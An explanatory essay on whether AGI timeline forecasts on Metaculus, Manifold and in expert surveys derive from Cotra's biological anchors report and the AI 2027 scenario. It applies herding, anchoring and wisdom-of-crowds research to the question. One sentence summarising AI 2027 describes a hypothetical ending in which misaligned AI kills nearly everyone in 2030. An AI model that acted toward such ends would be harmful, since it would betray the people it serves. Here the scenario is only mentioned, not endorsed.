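# Do AI forecasters and prediction markets take their dates from famous timeline reports?

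## The reports, the forecasters and the question

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed method for forecasting when it will arrive, so people who want a date mostly consult forecasting websites, prediction markets (where traders bet on events), surveys of AI researchers, and a few long reports by specialists. Each source gives a timeline, meaning a probability distribution over the arrival date. People usually summarize a timeline by its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

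Some of these medians are close together, and writers on AI often treat that as a reason to believe them. In a review of timeline forecasts, the research group Epoch AI listed a median of 2039 from the forecasting site Metaculus in October 2022, 2043 from the forecasting team Samotsvety, and 2040 from Ajeya Cotra, who had written the most influential report on the subject two years before. This agreement gives some weight to the early 2040s if the three forecasts were made independently, but it adds little if the other forecasters had read Cotra's report and settled near her date. Epoch AI's staff noted that forecasts made by judgement may use the explicit models as inputs.

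Not all the dates agree. The same review gives 2059 for a 2022 survey of AI researchers. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a June 2026 median of 2050 from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The groups agree more reliably on direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an overview of five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. This shared shift needs explaining as much as the similar dates do. Two reports are the main candidates for a common source.

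### The biological anchors report

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, asked Cotra, then a researcher on its staff, to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra explained that she made this measurable by asking when the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She did most of the work between about May 2019 and July 2020, and released it that September as a draft. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she asked readers not to share its key graphics widely because many of the numbers were still changing.

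Her method compares the computation needed to train a transformative model with the computation a developer could afford, both counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single steps of arithmetic). The amount needed falls as algorithms improve, while the amount a developer could afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The method uses the year when the affordable amount overtakes the amount needed as a proxy for the arrival date.

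Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra had to guess how much computation it would take, using six biological reference points, the "anchors" of the title. The middle three start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. They assume a model roughly ten times that size, because designed things tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, and extrapolate from known training runs to a total of between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. The other three use quantities such as the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, or all the computation in animal brains over the whole of evolution. Cotra weighted the six into a single distribution and combined it with forecasts of price, spending and algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander summarised the result in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and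 almost 80% by 2100.

(An anchor here is only a point of reference. The word has nothing to do with anchoring, the psychological bias, which comes up below and throughout the later sections.)

Many people who follow the subject closely now think 2052 is much too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander put the current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He traced most of the error to Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the later figure was about 200%. With the smaller errors included, the effective computation available for training grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold in the model. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Alexander puts the requirement about twelve orders of magnitude higher. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that gap in about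 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in less than 12. (The full model uses a wide range of requirements and gives a later median than this simple division does.) By 2022, Cotra had moved her own forecast to about 2040.

The LEAP panel's 2050 is two years from Cotra's 2052, but it came six years later and concerns a different event, and there is no reason to think the panel got it from her. Similar dates are weak evidence of copying. A report can also have a great deal of influence without passing on its date. A reader reviewing the report beneath Cotra's post called it the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines and urged people to derive their own from variations on her model, which would mean taking nearly everything from Cotra except the median. The same reader thought her computation requirement was substantially too high, and lowering it would make the date earlier.

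### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated events over the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work, and his co-authors included Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record. In the scenario, AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026, mostly at coding. Early in 2027 they come close to automating coding, China steals the leading American company's model, and AI systems begin to speed up the research that produces their successors. Within about a year they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The scenario has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down a little and, with some luck, things turn out well.

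The 2027 in the title of *AI 2027* was never the whole team's median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031 (both have revised them since). In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told Filan that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that by the end the team members saw it as close to their mode, the single most likely year. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, advised readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

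The gap between mode and median is normal for this sort of forecast. AGI might come in 2060 or never, but it can't come in the past, so the distribution has a long tail on the late side that pulls the median later than the mode. The gap matters when looking for copied dates, because two people can take different dates from the same report. Someone who remembers the title may take 2027, while someone who reads the explanations of the forecast may take a date from 2028 to the early 2030s.

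### Who might be following

Metaculus is the most quoted of the forecasters that might take their dates from the reports. It combines its users' probability distributions into a community prediction that gives recent forecasts more weight. About 1,900 people have forecast its general AI question. 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI, which would also make them more likely than most people to have read both reports. They may not need to look for the reports, because by mid-November 2026 the question's page, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, listed the AI 2027 team's newest timelines update among its "key factors".

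Manifold's traders use play money, while those on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money. Some of Manifold's AGI markets cite Metaculus forecasts. The description of *AGI When?*, which has attracted about 1,100 traders, gives July 2028, the Metaculus median when the market opened. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* also opens with a Metaculus date. Traders on either page see the Metaculus date before they bet, so agreement between the two sites is weaker evidence than it looks, regardless of what either crowd thinks of Cotra or Kokotajlo.

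AI researchers who answer surveys are less closely connected to the timeline reports and the forecasters. For its 2022 survey, the research group AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 replied. These researchers know the technology, but 80,000 Hours points out that forecasting is a different skill from research. Their predicted dates have tended to be later than Metaculus's.

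With small forecasting groups, overlap of people is as much a problem as influence. Eight members of Samotsvety produced its AGI forecast. Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, went on to co-write AI 2027, so if the two groups agree, some of the agreement may come from his involvement in both.

### Two Metaculus questions that need keeping apart

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. Anthony (2020) posted question 3479, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. Question 5121, whose title differs only in omitting "weakly", followed in August. Both require one unified system to pass every test, so a collection of specialised programs would not count.

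| | Question 3479, "weakly general AI" | Question 5121, "general AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Tests that a typical college-educated person can easily pass | Tests that at least some people can pass |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
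| Other tests include | 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, read from images of the pages; learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and exploring all 24 rooms | 90% average on a broad set of exam questions; 90% on interview-level programming problems; assembling a complex model car from instructions |
| Median in late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |

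The last row shows that Metaculus gave dates more than five years apart on the same day, for two different questions. A writer who quotes "the Metaculus AGI forecast" from one question in spring and from the other in autumn will report a shift that no forecaster made. By late 2026 the forecast on the general AI question was April 2030, still later than the forecast on the weak one a year earlier. This report therefore names the question whenever it gives a Metaculus date.

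80,000 Hours calls the general AI question's definition too strict, because it includes a robotics test, and also too loose, because a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question with only 23 traders, requires at least 75% on every subject in the exam set as well as the 90% average. The text of the Metaculus page in March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, does not include the 75% minimum.

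### Four people who all say June

Suppose a town closes its bridge for repairs, and the local paper reports that the bridge will reopen in June. A few weeks later someone asks four residents for their best guess, and all four say June.

The baker half-remembers the headline. She doesn't trust the paper and means to make up her own mind, but she starts from June and her estimate stays close to it. This is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number seen beforehand, whether or not the number is informative, so a June date on a concert poster might have had the same effect.

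The teacher knows that the reporter talked to the engineers and that he didn't, so he deliberately adopts her date. This is deference, and it may well be sensible.

The postman had reached his own estimate of September by talking with the workmen. He drops it because everyone on his round says June, even though they all got that date from the same story. This is herding, which means moving towards other people's forecasts by more than the information in them justifies.

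The cyclist, who never saw the paper, passes the site every morning, notices that the new deck has gone in early, and moves her guess from September to June. This is independent updating, because she revised her guess based on her own reading of the evidence.

Counting four separate votes for June is misleading, because three of them come from the reporter's conversation with the engineers and only the cyclist adds new information. The teacher made no mistake, but his answer still shouldn't count as a second source.

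Real forecasters are harder to sort than these four, because one person can do several of these things within a couple of years. Lifland's record of his own AGI median, published on the AI Futures Project's blog, is an example. His median was 2050 in July 2022 and 2038 in January 2024, a change he attributes to faster progress than he had expected and "perhaps further digesting Ajeya's update". By the middle of 2024 it was 2035, at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. In December he moved it to 2032, after early versions of his team's own model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI systems did better than he had predicted on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research skills. He writes that he forgets why he made the first two changes, and that the reasons he gives for them are his best guess.

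## Why copying a report and reading the same evidence look alike

Lifland could not say for certain why his own median had moved, and an outsider who sees only the dates knows even less. If a hundred people shorten their timelines in the same month, they may all have read the same report, or they may all have noticed the same progress in AI. The dates would look the same in either case.

Economists call this the reflection problem. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, explained the name by imagining an observer who sees a person and the person's mirror image move at almost the same moment. The image might be causing the person to move, the person might be causing the image to move, or both might be responding to something else. No number of further observations will show which is true unless the observer knows something about optics and about people.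 Timelines have the same three possible explanations. Forecasters may change their dates because of a report. The report may instead be influenced by the forecasters, since its authors talk to them and sometimes belong to the same teams. Or both may be responding to a new model.

More data of the same kind does not help much. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the working paper for his well-known 1993 article, put the problem in an equation. Adapted to forecasting, it reads:

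forecaster's date = β × (the group's average date) + (effect of the forecaster's own evidence)

β measures how much each forecaster's date moves in response to the group's. Suppose some news would by itself bring each forecaster's date forward by two years, and β is 0.5, so each forecaster also moves by half of the group's shift. The group's shift, m, then satisfies m = 2 + 0.5m, so m is four years. A group whose members ignore each other (β = 0) but think the news by itself justifies a four-year shift would also move by four years.

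Researchers could in principle estimate β by comparing people in the same group who have different evidence. Manski proved that this fails when a person's group determines the evidence they see. People who follow AI forecasting are close to this case, because they see much the same model releases and benchmark scores within days of each other. Manski also showed that researchers who don't already know whose views people attend to can't infer this from people's behaviour alone.

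Financial economists have the same trouble when fund managers all sell at once. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, separate intentional herding, where investors copy others, from spurious herding, where investors with similar problems and information make similar decisions. If everyone sells shares because interest rates rise, that is spurious herding, and it is efficient. They think it may be impossible to distinguish the two using trading data. They suggest subtracting the effect of public news and checking whether the remaining trades still move together. This is hard for shares, because nobody agrees on which news counts or how to measure it, and harder for AGI, because there is no accepted rule for how many years a benchmark result should take off a timeline.

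### Fifty forecasters and one report

We can calculate the harm from shared information in a simple case. Suppose fifty forecasters each have a private estimate of the year AGI will arrive. Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 years (a variance of 100). One report gives an estimate with an independent error of the same variance. Each forecaster reads the report and averages its estimate with their own, which is the most accurate way to combine two equally reliable estimates.

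The error in each published forecast is then half the forecaster's own error plus half the report's. Its variance is (100 + 100)/4, or 50, so each forecaster's standard deviation falls from 10 years to about 7. Reading the report makes each forecast more accurate on average, but any two forecasts now both include half the report's error. Their errors have a covariance of 100/4, or 25, and a correlation of 25/50, or 0.5.

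Averaging the fifty forecasts removes nearly all the private error, because the private errors tend to cancel, but it leaves the shared error unchanged. The report contributes 25 to the variance of the average and the private estimates contribute 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 5 years.

| What goes into the average | Standard deviation of its error |
|---|---|
| Fifty forecasts, each half report and half private estimate | 5.05 years |
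| Fifty independent forecasts, each as accurate as those above | 1.00 year |
| Fifty private estimates, plus the report counted once | 1.40 years |
| Fifty private estimates and no report | 1.41 years |

So the report makes each forecaster more accurate, but it makes the error in the crowd's average more than three times as large as it would have been if nobody had read the report.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. When all the forecasts have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation r, that number is simple to derive. The variance of the average of n forecasts is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one, while for m independent forecasts it would be 1/m times. Setting these equal gives the effective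 number of forecasts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With fifty forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent forecasters is 50/25.5, or about 2. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because the effective number can't rise above 1/r, where r is the correlation, and that limit is 2 here.

The report's error shifts all fifty forecasts by the same amount, so it doesn't show up in the spread of their dates. They scatter around their average with a standard deviation of only 5 years. Someone who treated them as independent estimates would divide 5 by the square root of 50 and conclude that the average was good to within about 0.7 years, when the true figure is about seven times as large.

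Splitting the difference also assumes that forecasters care only about being right. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who also want to stay close to what everyone else does. Each person sees one public signal and one private signal. Let a be the precision of the public signal and b the precision of the private one (precision is one divided by the variance), and let c, between 0 and 1, be the weight a person puts on staying close to the others. The public signal then gets a weight of

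a / (a + b(1 − c))

When c is zero, forecasters give the public signal the weight that accuracy alone would call for, which is a half in the fifty-forecaster case. When c is 0.5, they give it two thirds. The forecasters in the model are still rational, because everyone knows that everyone else has seen the public signal, which makes it a good guide to what the others will do, however accurate it is. At two thirds, the correlation between any two of the fifty forecasters would be 0.8, and the effective number of forecasters would be about 1.2.

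Morris and Shin also worked out which weights would make the group's average as accurate as possible. Each person would have to give her private signal a weight of nb/(a + nb), which for the fifty forecasters is 50/51, or about 98%, and almost ignore the report. That would make her own forecast less accurate, so there's no reason to expect anyone to do it.

Some forecasters may stay close to the others to protect their reputations, though it isn't clear how many do. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model in which a fund manager who is unsure of her own ability copies the manager who went before her. If both turn out wrong, it looks like bad luck, but if she is wrong alone, she looks incompetent. A public commentator who says 2060 when everyone around her says 2030 runs a similar risk, but a researcher filling in an anonymous survey doesn't.

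Now suppose the forecasters share a benchmark result instead of a report. They all read it as pointing to the same year, and the error in that reading has a variance of 100. Each forecaster again averages that year with their own estimate. The variance of each forecast is still 50, the correlation 0.5 and the effective number about 2. Even if these fifty people have never read a timeline report or seen each other's forecasts, their agreement is no stronger evidence than agreement among fifty people who copied a report.

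### What still depends on the cause

That result holds only if everyone reads the benchmark in the same way, and here data starts to differ from opinion. A report comes with a date, but each forecaster has to translate a benchmark result into one, and people translate differently. Suppose half of the error variance of 100 comes from the result itself and half from each person's own translation. Each forecast still has a variance of 50, but the correlation between two of them falls to 0.25 and the effective number of forecasts rises to nearly 4. That is about twice as many as before, but still few for fifty people.

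An opinion may also rest on evidence that the reader has already used. If a report relies on the same benchmark results as a forecaster, averaging the report's date with the forecaster's own counts those results twice. The size of a report's error is hard to estimate. The biological anchors median depends on the weights Cotra chose for her six reference points, and no experiment can check those weights the way rerunning a benchmark can check its results.

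The cause of agreement matters more once people start to follow each other in sequence. The standard theory of this is the informational cascade, which *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines as a situation where a person does best to follow those ahead of her regardless of her own information. In an example from Bikhchandani and Sharma, several investors decide one after another whether to put money into a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right, say, 55% of the time, and sees the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them.

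Angela goes first and follows her signal. If she invests, Bob knows that her signal was good. If his is good as well, he invests. If his is bad, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. Claire comes third. When both of the others have invested, she knows that Angela's signal was good and that Bob's probably was, so even with a bad signal of her own she puts the chance that the project is good at about 52%, and she invests. She would have invested with either signal, so David, who comes fourth, learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position she was in and does the same, and so does everyone after him.

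From Claire onwards, the crowd stops learning. If the first four signals are good, good, bad, bad, everyone invests, but if the same four arrive in the opposite order, nobody does. With signals this weak, the crowd settles on the wrong choice 43.4% of the time, compared with 45% for someone who relied only on their own signal.

How far this carries over to timelines is doubtful. A timeline is a number or a whole distribution, whereas Angela and the others can only say yes or no. In a review of the later literature, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain that when people choose from a continuous range, a small difference in private information normally makes a small difference to the choice. Each choice therefore goes on revealing something, and a strict cascade doesn't form. Abhijit Banerjee's 1992 model, one of the first on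 the subject, does produce cascades with a continuous choice, but only because it rewards an exact hit and pays nothing for a near miss. Prices tend to prevent cascades too. In the simplest market models the price moves after each purchase, so that the next trader still gains by acting on what she privately knows. (This can fail if traders don't know how well informed the others are.)

Another kind of herding does survive a continuous choice, and it seems to fit timelines better. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, assume that people learn from those who went before them but forget that those people were also learning from others. The second person combines her own signal with the first person's. The third treats the first two forecasts as separate pieces of evidence, counting the first signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the number doubles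 with each further person, reaching 256 by the tenth. In simulations of their main example, 11% of the crowds became completely confident of the wrong answer.

In the fully rational theory of herding, a crowd can be wrong, but it can't be both very confident and often wrong. If a hundred people in a row choose the same restaurant, a rational onlooker infers that about two of them had their own reasons and the rest followed. A naive onlooker in Eyster and Rabin's model infers that all hundred had their own reasons, and so becomes overconfident.

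Timeline forecasts are repeated in much this way. Suppose Metaculus forecasters give a report half the weight, and Manifold traders, who see the Metaculus date at the top of their page, give that date half the weight. A careful reader then averages the dates from the report, Metaculus and Manifold. The report's share of her average is 58%, rather than the third she believes she gave it, because it makes up all of the first number, half of the second and a quarter of the third.

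*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, an online post, raises the same worry about the AI safety community. Its author suspects that people update on each other's timelines as if these were independent impressions, when they may all come from about ten people. The post suggests that people say whose view they are using when they give a date. For example, if the fifty forecasters all said that half of their forecast came from the report, anyone could recover the private estimates by doubling each forecast and subtracting the report's date. Averaging the private estimates would reduce the error from 5 years to 1.4.

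Finally, the cause determines what happens if the shared item turns out to be wrong. Someone who deferred to a report should move her forecast back if a mistake is found in it, while someone who read the benchmarks herself has no reason to change hers. If the benchmark result was wrong because the model had seen the answers in training, the second person should revise her forecast, and so should the first if the report used that result. Someone who merely anchored on a headline may not revise hers in either case, since she doesn't know the headline affected her.

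Cascades are especially easy to undo. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch show that a public signal weaker than one person's private information can break a cascade even after millions of people have joined it, because they were all relying on the first two or three. They give the example of a New Mexico village where 84 growers were offered a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers planting it rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

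### Tests that could separate the cases

The size of a shared shift can't show whether forecasters copied a report or read the same evidence independently, so a test has to measure something that would differ between the two cases.

Timing can help tell the two apart, because facts and arguments about them often come out on different days. When a report only re-analyses public figures, someone who had already worked through those figures has little reason to change their forecast, whereas someone who copies the report will change theirs. Similarly, if forecasts stay the same when a benchmark result comes out but move a month later when a well-known forecaster writes about it, that forecaster's opinion probably caused the change.

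Timing can also show that a report didn't cause part of a change, if the group's median had already moved most of the way before the report came out. Manski warns against relying too heavily on timing. Researchers who use time lags to separate influence from shared circumstances have to assume how long influence takes. In the studies he surveyed, some assumed no delay, some a few years and some a whole generation, usually without evidence. Forecasting sites provide better evidence because they record when each forecast came in. Even so, a person may read a report in April, update her forecast in June, and appear to be responding to a model released in May. Reports also circulate as drafts, so someone influenced by a draft can appear to have reached the same view before the report came out.

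The spread of the forecasts gives a more quantitative check. Suppose the private estimates average 2060 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and a report says 2040. If everyone moves halfway to the report's date, the average moves to 2050 and the standard deviation falls to 5 years. In general, if people give the report a weight w, the gap between their average and its date shrinks by a fraction w, and so does their spread. If the average moves to 2050 but the standard deviation stays at 10 years, people have all moved their dates by the same amount, as they would if each had decided that the news took ten years off their own timeline.

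Individual forecasts help distinguish copying from reading the same evidence, because a published date pulls forecasts toward it from both sides. A forecaster who was at 2030 should move later after reading a report that says 2040. News of fast progress should make very few people move later, though some will if they had expected even faster progress. The comparison has to follow the same people throughout, because a change in who takes part could shift the median and produce either pattern. The spread of forecasts will also narrow without any copying if everyone translates a benchmark result into the same year.

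Comparing people who saw a report with people who didn't comes closest to dealing directly with the reflection problem. Manski points out that people can't respond to a group's behaviour unless they know what it is, and that researchers rarely check whether people know. If both groups see the same model releases but only one sees the report, the difference in how much their forecasts shift is an estimate of the report's effect.

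The people who read long reports about AI are also the ones who follow AI news most closely, so readers and non-readers see different evidence. This can make a report's effect look larger than it was. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem by choosing at random who sees a number. But a Manifold trader who has never heard of Cotra may still have seen a Metaculus date that her report influenced, and counting that trader as unexposed makes the report's effect look smaller than it was.

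Later reversals are the remaining source of evidence, and the most useful kind is a correction to a report when nothing else has changed. Forecasters who gave the report half the weight should then shift their dates by half the correction, and forecasters who relied only on their own reading of the evidence shouldn't shift at all. Such corrections are rare because authors usually revise their reports when the world has changed, which gives every forecaster a reason to shift.

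### How far a good re-analysis should move people

A serious objection to the first of these tests is that a report with no new data can still contain new information, because working out what known facts imply is difficult and slow. Few of Cotra's readers had done anything like her year or so of work, so those who moved towards her date may simply have learned something from her report.

One commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* criticized the biological anchors model using results that were already public. He argued that if the model were applied to matching primate vision or the brain's language areas, it would predict far more computation than those achievements had taken. The person who replied defended the model as the best one publicly available, but agreed that its computation requirements were orders of magnitude too high. A reader who shortened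 her timeline after following this argument would have been updating on evidence, even though none of it was new.

How far a reader should move depends on how the report's errors relate to her own. If V is the variance of her own estimate, R the variance of the report's, and C the covariance between the two errors, the most accurate weight to give the report is

(V − C) / (V + R − 2C)

The weight is a half when the reader's estimate and the report are equally accurate, as it was for the fifty forecasters. If the report is a noisier version of a calculation the reader has already done, C equals V and the weight is zero. If the reader's estimate is a rough version of the report's more careful calculation, C equals R and the weight is one, so she should adopt the report's date. Almost any response between ignoring a report and copying it exactly could therefore be rational for some reader, and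 an outsider can't observe C.

A reader who moves towards a report's date therefore isn't necessarily herding, since they may have moved by the right amount. The move does show dependence, which is all the effective-number formula requires. If fifty people sensibly defer to Cotra, their agreement still counts as fewer than fifty independent opinions.

To show that people overreact, a test has to find responses that the objection doesn't cover. For example, a forecaster who has read a report and given it the right weight has no reason to change her forecast again when a newspaper summarises it. Nor does a reader of AI 2027 have reason to take her median from its title. Overreaction should also show up in later forecasts. People who gave a report too much weight should, on average, move part of the way back as their own evidence accumulates, whereas if they gave it the right weight, nobody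 could predict from their first revision which way they would revise next. Statistical tests for excess movement in forecasts use the same idea, but they need many revisions, and a single reversal after a single report could easily be the result of disappointing news about AI.

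## Experiments on anchors and on seeing other people's forecasts

Researchers can't rerun 2020 without the biological anchors report, but in a laboratory they can randomly choose who sees a number. Psychologists have run such experiments for fifty years, mostly with questions whose answers they already knew.

In the classic 1974 anchoring experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number it landed on. Then they asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, according to *Anchoring and Adjustment*, an online essay about the bias. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

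The two numbers on the wheel were 55 points apart and the estimates were 20 points apart, so the gap between the estimates was about 36% of the gap on the wheel. A share of 0% would mean people ignored the wheel, and 100% would mean they copied it. This share works like the weight a forecaster gives to a report.

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues reported the Many Labs project, which retested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. They tested anchoring with four questions, and on every question the high anchor produced higher estimates than the low one in all 36 samples. The gap between the two groups ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, while only one of the other twelve effects exceeded one standard deviation.

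| Question | Low anchor | High anchor | Average answer after low anchor | Average answer after high anchor | Movement as a share of the gap between anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 | 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 47% |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 | 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 41% |
| Height of Mount Everest, in feet | 2,000 | 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 52% |
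| Distance from San Francisco to New York, in miles | 1,500 | 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 25% |

Not all of this movement is a mistake. The Many Labs anchors were true statements, for example that fewer than 50,000 babies are born in the US each day, and someone with no idea of the birth rate could reasonably take 50,000 as a hint. The share was smallest for the distance to New York, which many participants probably knew something about.

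Anchoring is weaker when people know that the number is random. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, but the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or just happened to be nearby. The economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis rolled dice in front of 79 students and then asked them at what price they would sell various goods. The rolls made no difference to the prices. An earlier experiment that used the last two digits of people's social security numbers as anchors had found a very large effect.

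*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested several of these conditions directly on 1,968 people. Less informative anchors had smaller effects, and people who felt they knew more about a subject anchored less. Paying people for accuracy made little or no difference, as Tversky and Kahneman had found, although the earlier meta-analysis had linked it to weaker anchoring.

The evidence on expertise is less settled. Earlier studies variously found that experts anchored less than novices, about as much, or more. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports two experiments on a perceptual estimation task, and in both, people who were trained beforehand anchored less. The relevance of the anchor made no difference, which conflicts with the metastudy, perhaps because the tasks were different. It's doubtful that this protection extends to AGI forecasters, because nobody has practised dating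 the arrival of AGI and then found out how accurate they were. A report's date is also clearly relevant, and relevant numbers have had strong effects in most of this research.

Anchoring may also make forecasters' date ranges too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed studies in which people gave ranges they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value, but the true value fell outside about 30% of the time. They blamed this partly on anchoring, saying that people start from their best estimate and don't move far enough in either direction. A forecaster who takes her median from a report and works outwards is likely to make her range too narrow.

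### Seeing other people's estimates

AGI forecasters mostly see numbers from each other, whereas participants in an anchoring experiment get theirs from the experimenter. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied how people respond to each other's estimates, using 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and gave five successive estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006 (198). For two questions they learned nothing about the others' estimates, for two they saw the group's average from the previous round, and for two they saw everyone's estimates. The researchers paid students for accuracy, not for agreeing with each other.

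When the students could see each other's estimates, the spread shrank sharply, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The truth was also closer to the edge of the group's range. The researchers measured this by counting the estimates above and below the truth and taking the smaller count. For a group of 12, this is 6 when the truth is in the middle and 0 when it is outside the range. Seeing other people's estimates lowered the count by about 1. The students also became more confident than they did when they worked alone, even though nobody told them the right answer until after the fifth estimate.

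This result surprised Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014). Their paper, *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, describes a similar experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in which the students could also talk. They answered 16 questions, discussed each one for 90 seconds in an online chat with 8 to 10 people, and then answered again. The students who talked improved on 12 of the questions, while a control group that answered twice without talking improved on none. When the researchers paid the students who talked for their own accuracy, their typical error on the circumference of the Earth (24,901 miles) fell from 20,500 miles to about 7,100. The spread of the estimates narrowed on more than 80% of the questions.

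Gürçay and colleagues suggest that people weigh the group's view according to how accurate they think they are compared with its other members. In their model, someone in a group of ten who thinks four of the others are less accurate than she is puts 40% of the weight on her own first estimate and 60% on the group's median.

These two experiments seem to contradict each other, but they measured different things. Lorenz and colleagues looked at the error of the group's average, while Gürçay and colleagues looked at the errors of individuals. A simple identity connects them:

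average squared error of the individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates

If the estimates move closer together and the group's average stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. So the Zurich students improved, though their groups didn't. The fifty forecasters who each averaged a report with their own estimate are a more extreme case, because the individuals improved while the crowd's average got worse. The individuals' expected squared error fell from 100 to 50 on average, while the crowd's rose from 2 to 25.5 and the variance of the estimates fell from 98 to 24.5.

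Some of the improvement in Pennsylvania probably came from students talking to each other, since one who remembered the size of the Earth could tell the others. No AGI forecaster knows when AGI will arrive, though some may know facts that the others don't.

Zhi Da and Xing Huang found the same split between individuals and crowds outside the laboratory in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2020), a study of Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Users who looked at more public information before forecasting gave less weight to what they knew privately. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the site's consensus became less accurate because it included less of their private knowledge. People who look up more information may differ in other ways, so Da and Huang also worked with the site to restrict what users could see, choosing the users and stocks at random. The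 consensus was more accurate when people forecast independently, and in November 2015 Estimize switched to a format that hides other people's forecasts.

Of these experiments, Da and Huang's is the most like a forecasting site for AGI, because its participants made real forecasts on a public platform with a visible consensus. The main difference is that companies report their earnings every few months, so Estimize could check whether the consensus was more accurate when it was hidden from users, and users could learn how much to trust each other. Neither is possible on a site that forecasts AGI until AGI arrives.

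### When influence improves the average

Influence can improve a group's average. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to a control group, a decentralised network in which everyone was connected to the same number of others, or a centralised network in which some people had far more influence than the rest.

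In the decentralised networks, the group's average moved closer to the truth because the people who were more accurate at the start changed their estimates less. For example, if the true answer is 100 and two people guess 110 and 190, their average is 150. If the first person then moves a tenth of the way to that average and the second moves halfway, their new guesses are 114 and 170, and the average falls to 142. In the centralised networks, the result depended on how accurate the most influential people were.

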